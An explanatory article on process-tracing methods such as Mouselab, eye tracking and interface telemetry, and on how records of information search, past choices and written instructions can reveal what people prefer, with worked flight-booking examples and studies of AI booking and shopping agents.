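# Using records of information search to infer what people prefer

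## What is process-tracing data and how is it recorded?

Process tracing means recording what people do while they decide, such as looking up, comparing and rereading the details of flats before renting one. Decision researchers have recorded this behaviour for about fifty years, first with cards in envelopes and later with computer mice and eye trackers. *Process-tracing methods in decision making* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) defines the resulting data as "time-dependent, predecisional observations", meaning that each observation is tied to a point in time and comes before the choice. This definition also covers spoken thoughts, heart rate and brain scans. The kind of process data that an ordinary computer can collect is a record of what a person inspects, in what order and for how long.

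Researchers first wanted process-tracing data because rival theories of decision making often predict the same choices and differ only in the steps that lead to them. A newer use is in artificial intelligence, where a program that books travel or a chatbot trained to give answers people like depends on information about what people prefer. That information comes mostly from past choices, ratings and written instructions. A record of how a person searched might add to it, or might mislead, since people look at things for many reasons besides liking them.

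### A traveller and three flights

Suppose a traveller is choosing among three flights to the same city.

| | Price | Layover | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | $310 | 4 hours | 6:10 am |
| Flight B | $390 | 1 hour | 9:30 am |
| Flight C | $520 | none | 1:15 pm |

The traveller books flight B. The airline's sales record holds that one fact, and an economist who infers preferences from choices would conclude that the traveller likes B at least as much as A or C. Now suppose the booking page keeps all nine values covered until the traveller points at them, and logs every opening. The trace, meaning the record of this one decision, might look like this:

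| Step | Value opened | Seconds open | Move from the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, price | 0.9 | |
| 2 | B, price | 0.8 | same attribute |
| 3 | C, price | 0.7 | same attribute |
| 4 | A, layover | 1.4 | neither |
| 5 | B, layover | 1.1 | same attribute |
| 6 | B, departure | 1.0 | same option |
| 7 | A, departure | 1.2 | same attribute |
| 8 | A, layover | 1.6 | same option |
| 9 | B, layover | 0.8 | same attribute |

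The traveller books twelve seconds after the page appears. The most natural interpretation is that they ruled out C because of its price, seriously considered A, and rejected A because of its four-hour layover. But they may have gone back to A's layover at step 8 because they had forgotten the number. They never learned that C had no layover. None of this is in the sales record.

### How researchers record the search

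A page that hides its values until the participant opens them is a modern version of the information board. The psychologist John Payne pioneered the technique in 1976, according to *The role of process data in the development and testing* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard, 2011). Participants opened envelopes with cards inside, and the researcher noted which ones they opened and in what order. The method is less natural than an everyday search for information because someone else has already decided which facts belong in the table. In another technique, active information search, participants get only a bare description of a problem and must ask for anything else they want to know. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues report that people in such studies often never ask about probabilities, which the standard tables of gambles include. So a participant may open a cell mainly because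 the researcher put it in the table.

Mouselab is a computer version of the board. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, describe a matrix of labelled boxes on the screen. A box opens when the cursor enters it and closes when the cursor leaves, so only one value is visible at a time. The program logs the order in which boxes are opened and how long each stays open. They calculated that people can move the mouse between boxes in under a tenth of a second, and argued that the pace of search therefore depends mostly on how long people take to decide where to point. *Monitoring information acquisition processes on the Web* describes MouselabWEB, a later open-source version that runs in ordinary browsers.

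Uncovering a value with a mouse takes longer than glancing at it. People tend to search more systematically when each look requires a mouse movement, though comparisons with eye tracking have found effects of different sizes. In *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022) infer how people plan from their clicks. They accept that in their field, too, the method of observation may disturb the decision.

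The cursor's path can be informative even when nothing on the screen is hidden. Software such as MouseTracker records the path towards the chosen option and measures how far it bends away from a straight line. A bend towards the rejected option suggests that the person was somewhat drawn to it. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues describe an experiment by Johnson and Koop with gambles over gains. People who chose the safer gamble moved straight to it, while those who chose the riskier one first drifted slightly towards the safer one. Cursor paths can show hesitation between options, but they provide little information about which facts caused it.

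Of the process-tracing methods, eye tracking records what people look at most directly. According to *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* (Wedel, Pieters and van der Lans, 2023), the eye sees only about one percent of the visual field sharply, so people have to keep moving it. The eye jumps three to six times a second and rests for roughly 100 to 400 milliseconds between jumps. People take in visual detail during these rests, which are called fixations. A laboratory tracker shines invisible infrared light at the eye and films the reflection from the cornea. After a short calibration, it computes where on the screen the person is looking.

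Common commercial eye trackers record gaze position 50 or 60 times a second, with an error of at most half a degree of visual angle, or about four millimetres on a screen 41 centimetres away. Wedel and colleagues estimate that a hundred people making twenty ten-second decisions produce about a million data points, which software then condenses into fixations.

Where a person looks is not quite the same as what they are processing. Wedel and colleagues consider eye movements a valid indicator of attention in most natural decision tasks. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues are more cautious and describe the link between fixation and processing as an assumption that researchers are still examining.

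Webcams let researchers track people's gaze without bringing them to a laboratory. The most widely used webcam software in behavioural research is WebGazer, a free program that runs in the browser. *Webcams as Windows to the Mind* (2024) explains that one component finds the pupils in the video and another estimates where on the screen the person is looking. The program calibrates itself on mouse clicks, on the assumption that people look where they click. Early versions returned estimates at irregular intervals of 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Yang and Krajbich (2021), in *Webcam-based online eye-tracking for behavioral research*, cut the intervals to 20 to 30 milliseconds and replicated laboratory findings about gaze and choice with people at home.

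Gaze position is harder to measure accurately. *EasyEyes* (2025), a paper on online vision experiments, cites errors of up to 4 degrees for WebGazer, against 0.5 degrees for the EyeLink 1000, a standard laboratory instrument, and notes that an external high-resolution webcam can reduce the error to 1.5 degrees. Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026), in *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, found much larger errors. Their 20 participants followed targets on a screen 28.8 centimetres wide, and the average error ranged from 13.6 degrees (about 10 centimetres on the screen) with the sparsest calibration to 10.3 degrees (about 7.6 centimetres) with the densest. If the flight table filled that screen, each cell would be 9.6 centimetres wide and 6 high, so the software would often record a look at one flight as a look at its neighbour.

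Those figures are probably near the pessimistic end. Psarra and colleagues used the 2016 version of the program and counted every estimate made while a target was visible, which would include those made while the eye was still moving toward it. Munoz, Maksimenko and colleagues (2025) provide a more useful comparison for choice tasks in *In-lab versus web-based eye-tracking in decision-making*, where they tested WebGazer against an EyeLink. On large displays with simple tables, the two gave comparable gaze patterns and comparable estimates when the researchers fitted models of choice to the data. The webcam was less reliable on small displays and with complex tables. It can therefore track how someone compares three flights on a desktop monitor, but probably not how they search a long list on a phone.

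Tracking how people read prose requires more precision, because the eye moves only a word or so at a time. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) judged webcams unsuitable for this. For PreferRead, a dataset of people comparing chatbot answers, they blurred the text and had readers reveal it by moving the cursor along each line. The program logs when the cursor enters and leaves each character and adds up the times for each word. It then discards visits shorter than 160 milliseconds or longer than 4 seconds, assuming that the reader was either passing over the word or not reading. This method can record word-by-word reading times from anyone with a browser, but readers cannot glance ahead to see whether a paragraph is worth reading.

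Annotators in that dataset read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. AI developers use many such labels to train a reward model, a program that learns to score the preferred answer higher than the rejected one. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Decision time and interface telemetry can also be recorded, and neither needs a special task. Decision time is the interval between the appearance of the options and the choice, and any program can log it. The traveller's decision time is twelve seconds, which includes reading, comparing, moving the hand and possibly some time spent not thinking about the flights. Interface telemetry is the automatic log of clicks, scrolling, cursor position and timing that many websites and programs already keep. A normal booking page shows all nine flight values at once, so the telemetry might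 contain only one scroll, one click on B's details and the booking. Cursor position gives some evidence of what the traveller read, because gaze typically follows the cursor, but the cursor can also sit in the margin while the traveller looks elsewhere.

To learn exactly which fact a person inspected, a researcher has to hide the facts or film the person's eyes, and both change the situation. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues call this distortion risk. It includes the effect of knowing that one is being watched, changes in strategy caused by the format of the information, and how far the set-up is from ordinary life. They add that for most methods nobody has measured the distortion systematically, so the last column below is based on judgment.

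| Method | Precision | Cost and setting | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes and cards | Order of openings, no timing | Cheap materials, laboratory | High: the person fetches each fact by hand |
| Mouselab | Exact cell, timed to 1/60 second (Payne and colleagues) | Free web version, many people at once | Moderate: one visible fact at a time |
| Cursor trajectory | Full path of the hand | Free software, several people at once | Low |
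| Infrared eye tracker | About 0.5 degrees, 50 to 60 readings a second (Wedel and colleagues) | Commercial equipment, usually one person at a time | Low to moderate: calibration, sometimes a chin rest |
| Webcam | About 4 degrees (*EasyEyes*) or 10 to 14 (Psarra and colleagues) | Free software, at home | Moderate: camera on, head still |
| Blurred text | Single words | $3 per person for a tutorial and ten comparisons (de Langis and colleagues) | Moderate: no glancing ahead |
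| Interface telemetry | Exact clicks, uncertain reading | Almost free once a site keeps logs | Hardly noticeable |

### Turning a trace into numbers

Dwell time is the total time a person spends on one option or one piece of information. The traveller spent 5.1 seconds on A, 3.7 on B and 0.7 on C, but did not book A, the flight with the longest dwell time. Across the three flights, they spent 4.9 of the 9.5 seconds on the layover attribute. Fixation count is the number of fixations on an item. On an information board, the nearest equivalent is the number of openings, which was four for A, four for B and one for C.

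Revisits are returns to an item already seen, and the count depends on the unit. The traveller reopened two cells, both layovers, but returned four times to a flight after looking at another. De Langis and colleagues count a return to a passage only if the reader stays for at least a second, because a cursor often crosses text on its way somewhere else. Revisits are useful because they tend to accompany comparison. In a supermarket study, *Using eye-tracking to trace a cognitive process*, shoppers who were deciding what to buy looked back at products more often in the later, evaluating stage than shoppers who were searching for a product did at the same stage. The traveller opened seven of the nine cells, so the share of information opened is 78 percent.

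Transitions are the moves from one piece of information to the next. An option-wise move stays with the same flight and changes the attribute, and an attribute-wise move does the reverse. Payne's search index combines them:

search index = (option-wise moves − attribute-wise moves) / (option-wise moves + attribute-wise moves)

The index runs from −1, for someone who only compares across options, to +1, for someone who only reads within them. The traveller made two option-wise moves and five attribute-wise ones. The jump from C's price to A's layover does not count because it changed both flight and attribute. The index is (2 − 5) / (2 + 5), or about −0.43, so the traveller searched mostly by attribute.

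Böckenholt and Hynan objected in 1994 that the index ignores how many options and attributes the table has. On a board with *n* options and *m* attributes, each cell shares its option with *m* − 1 other cells and its attribute with *n* − 1. Someone who opens cells at random will therefore score about (*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *n* − 2). For three flights and three attributes that is zero, as it should be. For ten flights and three attributes it is −0.64, so a person clicking at random would appear to search by attribute more than the traveller did. Böckenholt and Hynan's replacement corrects for this, and Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues called it the preferred index in 2011. Values of the older index can be compared only between tables with the same number of options and the same number of attributes.

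### Search patterns and decision strategies

The direction of search matters because different decision strategies require different information. Payne and colleagues describe the main ones as explicit procedures. In weighted adding, the person multiplies each value of an option by the importance of its attribute, adds the results and chooses the option with the highest total. In satisficing, the person considers options one at a time and stops at the first that meets a minimum standard on every attribute. In elimination by aspects, the person starts with the most important attribute, drops every option below a cutoff, and repeats this with the next attribute until one option is left. In the lexicographic strategy, the person chooses the option that is best on the most important attribute and ignores the other attributes unless there is a tie.

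Suppose the traveller cares most about price, will pay up to $400, accepts layovers of up to three hours and refuses to leave before eight. Pure versions of the four strategies would then leave these traces:

| Strategy | Order of search | Cells opened | Search index | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | All of A, all of B, all of C | 9 of 9 | +1 | Depends on the weights |
| Satisficing | A's price and layover, then all of B | 5 of 9 | +1 | B |
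| Elimination by aspects | Three prices, then the layovers of A and B | 5 of 9 | −1 | B |
| Lexicographic | Three prices | 3 of 9 | −1 | A |

Three of the four procedures can end with B, so we can't tell which one the traveller used from the booking alone. The index alone isn't enough either, because weighted adding and satisficing have the same value. We also need to know the share of information opened or how evenly attention was spread, since someone who weighs everything spreads their time fairly evenly over options and attributes, unlike someone who uses a shortcut. The +1 for weighted adding also depends on reading order. If the traveller reads A's row from left to right and B's from right to left to save a movement, the index falls to +0.5 even though the strategy hasn't changed.

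People rarely follow a single strategy throughout a real search. The traveller's first five openings are exactly those of elimination by aspects, but the traveller then goes back and forth between A and B. This looks like elimination to shorten the list, followed by a fuller comparison of the remaining options. Payne and colleagues included a mixture of this kind in their work because earlier studies had observed it.

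*The Adaptive Decision Maker* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1993) argues that people use shortcuts because they balance a strategy's effort against its accuracy. The 1986 report describes the computer simulations behind this idea. Payne and colleagues broke each strategy into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two, and counted the steps as effort. They scored accuracy on a scale where random choice gets 0 and weighted adding gets 1. When attributes differed greatly in importance, the lexicographic strategy reached about 90 percent of the accuracy of weighted adding with about 40 percent of the effort. When attributes were of similar importance and some options were plainly inferior, adding up the values without weights reached 89 percent with about half the effort. Under the tightest limit on the number of steps, elimination by aspects was the most accurate strategy in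 three of the four environments, because it considers every option at least once before reaching the limit.

Payne and colleagues then checked whether people behave this way. Sixteen students at Duke University each made 40 choices in Mouselab among four gambles with four possible outcomes, half the time with a 15-second limit. The limit cut the average number of boxes opened from 35.0 to 16.7 and the time per box from 0.67 to 0.49 seconds. It also moved the search index slightly towards search by attribute, from −0.22 to −0.28, but this shift narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The index moved much more, from −0.12 to −0.37, when one outcome was far more likely than the others, so that it made sense to compare the gambles on that outcome first.

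The same students produced both sets of numbers in one session, with the problems in random order. Their search changed with the time they had and the make-up of the options, but nothing suggests that their taste for money changed. Inferring preferences from a trace therefore requires knowing the search conditions, including how much time the person had and what the alternatives looked like.

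## What do choices and written instructions leave out?

An AI agent that books flights can learn what its user wants from past bookings or from a written instruction. Economists treat the bookings as revealed preference, and the instruction is a form of stated preference. Both leave out some of what the user wants, and search records are worth collecting only if they supply some of what is missing.

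### What a booking leaves open

The traveller in the flight example paid $390 for flight B, which has a one-hour layover. Suppose each hour of layover bothers them as much as an extra *w* dollars on the fare, and leaving at 6:10 am bothers them as much as an extra *e* dollars. If they preferred B to flight A, which costs $310 and has a four-hour layover, then

390 + *w* < 310 + 4*w* + *e*, which simplifies to 3*w* + *e* > 80

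If the early start doesn't bother them, *w* must be more than about $27. If they also preferred B to C, the $520 nonstop flight, then 390 + *w* < 520, so *w* must be less than $130. The booking therefore fits a traveller who would pay $30 to avoid an hour in an airport and one who would pay $120. It also fits someone who doesn't mind layovers, as long as they would pay more than $80 to avoid leaving at 6:10.

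More bookings at other prices would narrow this range, but the calculation would still assume that the traveller knew all the facts. According to the trace, this traveller never learned that C was nonstop, so the $130 limit has no basis. The error could be more serious for a second traveller who sorts the page by price, clicks on the first result and books A without seeing the layover. By the same arithmetic, we would infer that this person would pay less than $80 to avoid three extra hours in an airport. The sales record would be the same if they had seen the layover and accepted it, so an agent that learned from it might keep booking long layovers for someone who hates them.

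Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces this ambiguity to a 1960 paper in which Block and Marschak separated "perceptibility" from "desirability". A person who sometimes picks one option and sometimes another may have trouble seeing how they differ, or may like them about equally. Caplin argues that final choices alone can't show which is true and that economists need richer data. He mentions decision times and search patterns as early attempts, but he favours records of choices together with the facts that were true when people made them.

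Choices alone can reveal some preferences, but only with an assumption about attention. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that without one an observer can infer nothing, because a person might have picked an option after overlooking all the others. They assume that removing an option the person hadn't noticed leaves the set of noticed options unchanged. Suppose the traveller books B when all three flights are available but books A once C has sold out. Under the assumption, they must have noticed C, because removing it changed their choice. Since they noticed C and still booked B, they prefer B to C. The assumption would fail if removing an overlooked flight made the page less crowded and brought another flight to the traveller's notice. Even when it holds, the method works only if the same person faces nearly the same options twice and chooses differently.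 Formal models that use the search itself rely less on such coincidences.

Caring only slightly about an attribute also looks much like ignoring it. Survey researchers often estimate how many respondents ignore an attribute by sorting people into two groups, one that gives it some weight and one that gives it exactly zero. Such studies had estimated that 61 percent and even 90 percent of people ignored cost. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, suspected that the zero group included people with a weak but real concern. When they allowed the weights to vary more freely in three datasets, the estimated share of people ignoring an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to zero. The distinction matters because only someone who truly ignores cost would pay any price for a shorter layover.

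Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to infer preferences and mistakes together. They wrote a program that simulates a person planning a route to a place to eat. The simulated person may hold false beliefs about which places are open, and may be impatient, so that a reward *d* steps away shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures the impatience. The program then works backwards from observed actions with Bayes' rule:

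P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

Here "person" means a combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error. A combination gets a high probability if it was plausible to begin with and makes the observed actions likely.

In one test, a figure on a street grid ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Counting meals suggests a preference for donuts, but on the way to the café the figure took a longer route that avoided a donut shop, which makes sense for someone who prefers the café but expects to give in to temptation. The program put the probability of a preference for the café at 59 percent, and 54 percent of 50 human judges reached the same conclusion. In another version, a noodle shop was closed and the figure might not have known it, so the same detour could have been a failed trip for noodles. Evans and colleagues conclude that a few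 actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences.

This is modest evidence, because the figure had no real preferences to check the answer against. Agreement with human judges shows only that the program interprets behaviour roughly as people do. But the evidence for the café came from the route, which a list of meals would have left out.

### What people leave out of instructions

A written instruction could in principle resolve all of this. The traveller could write that they will pay up to $40 to avoid each hour of layover and won't leave before eight, but few people write instructions this detailed. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the person would have ruled out if they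 had thought of it.

People also leave out requirements when they instruct coding agents. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 records of people working with such agents in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, and found that 56 percent of the first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. They also built 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each, and gave AI agents instructions that covered at most two. Eight frontier models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with full instructions, even though they could have discovered every missing requirement by examining the project. The size of that drop depends on how much Liu and colleagues chose to leave out, so the 56 percent figure is a better guide to ordinary use. A booking agent has a harder task in one respect, because a traveller's dislike of layovers may not be recorded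 in any file on their computer.

### An experiment comparing choices with instructions

Ellis and Huang directly compared choices with written instructions. They recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267. Each person first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, which were shown with their average payment, variability and other summary figures. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them, and could look back at their own choices while writing. Finally, they chose between 13 new but similar pairs. Their bonus could depend on the agent's choices, so they had a financial reason to write a useful prompt.

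For each person, Ellis and Huang gave one agent the 13 earlier choices and another agent the prompt. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The researchers measured out-of-sample prediction, the share of the 13 new choices that each agent predicted correctly.

| Information used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
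| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt written by Claude from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, in a standard economic model of risk | 75% |

Choices have a statistically solid but small advantage over prompts of three percentage points, or about two fifths of a question out of 13. Even the full set of earlier choices improved on knowing nothing about the person by only a little over one question. The standard model, which describes each person by how averse to risk they are and how erratically they choose, had a result statistically indistinguishable from the language model's.

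Two earlier choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the hard pairs, or from pairs designed to expose known quirks in how people treat risk. Two choices from the easy pairs left the agent at 68 percent. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payment, so most people answered alike and their choices were less informative.

Claude's prompts show that text can carry nearly as much information as the choices. Claude saw the same 13 choices and got the same writing instructions as the person, but its prompts averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the human ones, and mentioned expected value far more often. Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. That seems right, but the result depends on which model writes the prompts. When they repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, its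 prompts did no better than the human ones, though GPT-5.4 reached 74 percent when it used Claude's prompts.

The gap was widest for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Suppose someone prefers a certain small prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefers a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller one. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the theory the person should prefer the same prize in both. Maurice Allais described such reversals in 1953. Ellis and Huang counted from zero to four departures per person. Among people with none, choices and prompts predicted about equally well. With each additional departure, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for the prompt-based agent and 2.6 points for the choice-based one. People who depart from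 the theory may find their preferences harder to describe, because they would have to explain how they treat probabilities as well as how much risk they accept.

People also differed widely from the average. Choices gave the better prediction for 46 percent of them, the prompt did for 28 percent, and the rest tied. People were poor judges of which group they were in. Before making the new choices, each had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56 percent picked the more accurate one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, so the wrong picks came mostly from mistaken beliefs about the agents. A product that asks users whether to learn from their history or their instructions would probably often get the wrong answer.

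Ellis and Huang recorded no traces, so their results provide a baseline. In this task, a trace would be useful if adding it to the 13 choices raised accuracy above 74 or 75 percent. The highest achievable accuracy is unknown but probably well below 100 percent, since people often choose differently when shown the same pair of lotteries twice. A trace might add more in a flight search, where people can easily miss a decisive fact, than in a task that sets out the key figures for both options.

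A developer would also have to decide what the agent should do when its sources conflict, and a trace would add another source. Ellis and Huang gave a third agent both the choices and the prompt. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent.

### Preferences that people form while choosing

The traveller example has so far assumed a fixed dislike of layovers, which choices and instructions reveal imperfectly. Many psychologists doubt that people have such fixed preferences for complex or unfamiliar decisions. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews two decades of experiments in which equivalent ways of asking for a preference produced opposite answers. In one, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino chose between a bet with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a bet with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. Each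 bet also carried a possible loss. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 87 percent of those who chose the safer bet then asked a higher selling price for the riskier one.

Economists tried to discredit this finding but reproduced it. Later experiments eliminated the reversals only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, all of which are absent when a person books one holiday.

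Slovic also describes a Mouselab study in which Schkade and Johnson examined people's search to find out why they reverse their preferences. When people reversed, they had spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs while setting prices than while choosing, but the shares hardly differed when they did not reverse. The question someone is answering can therefore change how they search, just as a time limit can.

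*Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) applies the idea to shopping. Because people can process only limited information, they often start without well-defined preferences and build them using whatever strategy suits the task. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) therefore compares measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology. The flight trace fits this view. After the first three openings, the traveller had seen only prices and might sincerely have told an agent to book the cheapest flight. The layover may have become important to them only when they saw that it was four hours.

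*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) turns a version of this into a test for AI shopping agents. It divides product features into three kinds: those people can state a preference about when asked, such as price; those for which they need to see examples; and the most technical, such as the choice between two fabrics, for which they need an explanation. In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation on at least one of ten features. Participants could state a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after an explanation. Saracay and colleagues did not check whether those new preferences lasted.

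Their benchmark, CoShop, has agents talk to simulated shoppers for up to five turns and then recommend clothes, films or books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it had their full preferences at the start, but only 27.6 percent of the time when it had to learn them in conversation. None of the five models exceeded 56 percent in any category when they had to learn preferences this way. The agents asked many questions and showed examples, but did not volunteer explanations of technical features. Giving two of the models the shopper's past ratings or purchases did not help noticeably. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, similarly includes preferences for niche options that a shopper would be unlikely to think of unprompted.

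CoShop tests a weaker claim than Slovic's. Each simulated shopper starts with a fixed target item and gradually becomes aware of its features. Real shoppers might want different things depending on what an agent showed them first, so an agent that offers examples and explanations may be shaping the preference it is trying to learn.

If preferences form during the decision, researchers have to specify when and how they measured them, whatever method they use. An instruction written before the search may be out of date by the end of it. Past choices are most informative about new choices made under similar conditions. When a trace shows a long look at an unfamiliar feature, the person may still be working out what it is, so the look is weak evidence of whether they like it.

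Predicting later choices still works as a test, because it doesn't require the preference to have existed beforehand. But Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what that person values. Similarly, a program that predicts what will hold a person's attention could be wrong about what they would want on reflection.

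## Why might the search for information reveal preferences?

Looking something up takes time and effort, so a careful person does it only when the answer could change their choice. Economists build this assumption into most models of attention. In Caplin's summary of those models, information has value only because it improves the decision that follows. If that is right, someone who checks a fact has shown that it matters to them. How much the search reveals depends on what they already knew, how much time and effort it took, and what else they could have looked up.

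### What a single look can show

Suppose the traveller has seen that flight A costs $310 and flight B $390, and knows that B has a one-hour layover. They think A's layover is equally likely to last one hour or four. As before, an hour of layover bothers them as much as an extra *w* dollars on the fare. We can ignore flight C and the departure times.

If *w* is $10, A is the better flight even with the long layover, because $310 + $40 is less than $390 + $10. Opening A's layover cell can't change the booking, so it is worth nothing. If *w* is $40, A is equivalent to a fare of $350 with the short layover and $470 with the long one, and B is equivalent to $430. Without looking, the traveller would book A, at an average of $410. If they look first, they can book A when its layover is short and B when it is long, which lowers the average to $390, so looking is worth $20 to them.

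In general, looking is useful only if the long layover would make A worse than B, which by the same arithmetic requires *w* to be above about $27.

Now suppose the traveller opens the cell, finds a one-hour layover and books A. We learn nothing about *w* from the booking, because the layovers are equal and A is cheaper, but we can infer from their decision to open the cell that *w* is at least $27. So a trace can contain information about preferences that the choice doesn't, even when we know everything about the options.

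Opening the cell reveals only limited information about *w*, though. A traveller whose *w* is above about $53 would book B if they couldn't look, so looking offers them only an even chance of saving $80 on the fare. That is worth $40 however large *w* gets, so the look can't distinguish a traveller who would pay $60 to avoid an hour of layover from one who would pay $200. Leaving the cell closed doesn't show indifference to layovers either. If A cost only $100, a traveller with a *w* of $60 would book it without checking, since even a four-hour layover wouldn't make B the better deal.

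### From looks to probabilities

People also open cells out of curiosity, or because the cursor happens to cross them, so it is safer to treat a look as evidence than as proof. Say there is an even chance that the traveller cares about layovers. A traveller who cares would open the layover cell with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't care would open it with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule then gives

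P(cares | opened) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

P(cares | not opened) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

Opening the cell triples the odds that the traveller cares, and leaving it closed divides them by seven. The closed cell is the stronger evidence here, but it is also easier to misread. If the traveller didn't know the cell existed, perhaps because it was below the edge of the screen, they would have left it closed whatever they wanted. The probability then stays at 0.5. An observer who isn't sure what the traveller knew has to average over the possibilities:

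| Chance that the traveller knew about the cell | Probability that they care, if they opened it | Probability that they care, if they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 39% |
| 0% | Cannot happen | 50% |

The middle column doesn't change because anyone who deliberately opens a cell must have known about it.

Greminger (2021), in *Optimal Search and Discovery*, builds this distinction into a model of shopping. A phone buyer can inspect only the phones they have heard of, and discovering others takes separate effort. Someone who stops early may not know about the remaining phones. Greminger shows that a model that assumes they knew about every phone will overestimate the effort of inspecting one, because it leaves out this reason for stopping.

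The figures of 0.9 and 0.3 are invented. A researcher would have to estimate such rates from people whose preferences were already known from another source, and the rates would apply only under similar conditions. In the experiment by Payne and colleagues, a 15-second limit halved the number of boxes people opened. An observer who applied rates estimated without time pressure to a traveller in a hurry would wrongly conclude that the traveller cared about very few things.

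### Why people may not look first at what they like best

With several options, a person also has to decide where to start. Martin Weitzman solved a simple case of this problem in 1979, and *Feasible Search Behavior* (Sato and Shirakawa, 2026) restates it. Each option is a closed box. The person knows what it costs to open and how likely each possible value is, but learns the actual value only by opening it. They can open boxes in any order, stop whenever they like and keep the best one they have opened.

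Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value *z*, which solves

*c* = E[max(*u* − *z*, 0)]

Here *c* is the cost of opening the box, *u* is its unknown value and E is the average over the possible values. The right-hand side is the average gain from opening the box for someone who already has *z*. The reservation value is the *z* at which that gain equals the cost. The best strategy is to open the closed box with the highest reservation value next, and to stop once the best value found exceeds the reservation values of all the boxes still closed.

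Consider two options that each cost 5 to inspect and are worth nothing if they don't pay off:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible payoff | 100 with probability 0.5 | 200 with probability 0.1 |
| Average payoff | 50 | 20 |
| Equation | 5 = 0.5 × (100 − *z*) | 5 = 0.1 × (200 − *z*) |
| Reservation value | 90 | 150 |

The person should inspect option 2 first, although its average payoff is less than half that of option 1. If it pays 200, they can stop and save the cost of inspecting option 1. If they started with option 1, inspecting option 2 would be worthwhile even after finding 100, so they would always pay to inspect both. Someone who follows the rule chooses option 1 in 45 percent of cases and option 2 in 10 percent, so they first inspect the option they are less likely to choose.

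People look first at options that might turn out to be outstanding and at options that are easy to inspect. If the cost of inspecting option 2 rose from 5 to 12, its reservation value would fall to 80 and the person should start with option 1, even though their tastes haven't changed. An observer who sees only the order of search can't separate how good the person thinks an option might be from how easy it is to inspect.

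An observer who trusts the rule can draw some firm conclusions. Opening one box before another shows that the first box's reservation value was at least as high as the second's. Stopping shows that the best option found was worth at least as much as the reservation value of every box left closed. Researchers who estimate preferences from shoppers' browsing records rely on inequalities like these.

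But people may not follow the rule closely. In the example, starting with the wrong option lowers the average result only from 55.5 to 55, so even a slightly careless person might do it. Gabaix, Laibson and Moloche found that a simpler rule predicted laboratory search better than the optimal strategy did, even in a problem easy enough for the researchers to calculate that strategy.

### When a look reveals only part of the answer

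Weitzman's rule assumes that opening a box reveals its full value, but a hotel's web page reveals less than that. Sato and Shirakawa let each inspection be anything from fully informative to useless, keep the rest of the model, and work out which search patterns are then possible.

The reservation value depends heavily on how much the person expects to learn. For option 1 above, it is 90 if inspection reveals everything. If inspection reveals nothing, the person must still inspect the option before taking it, so the reservation value is the average payoff minus the cost, or 45. For option 2, the corresponding values are 150 and 15. So someone who expects a detailed page for option 1 and a vague one for option 2 should inspect option 1 first, which reverses the earlier order.

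Sato and Shirakawa describe a search pattern by the probability that the person opens each box. They prove that the patterns consistent with some level of detail on each page form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners, and they give formulas for the corners. They also prove that a single way of revealing information can produce all of these patterns. This way of revealing information makes every search order equally good and leaves the person no better off than if the pages had revealed nothing.

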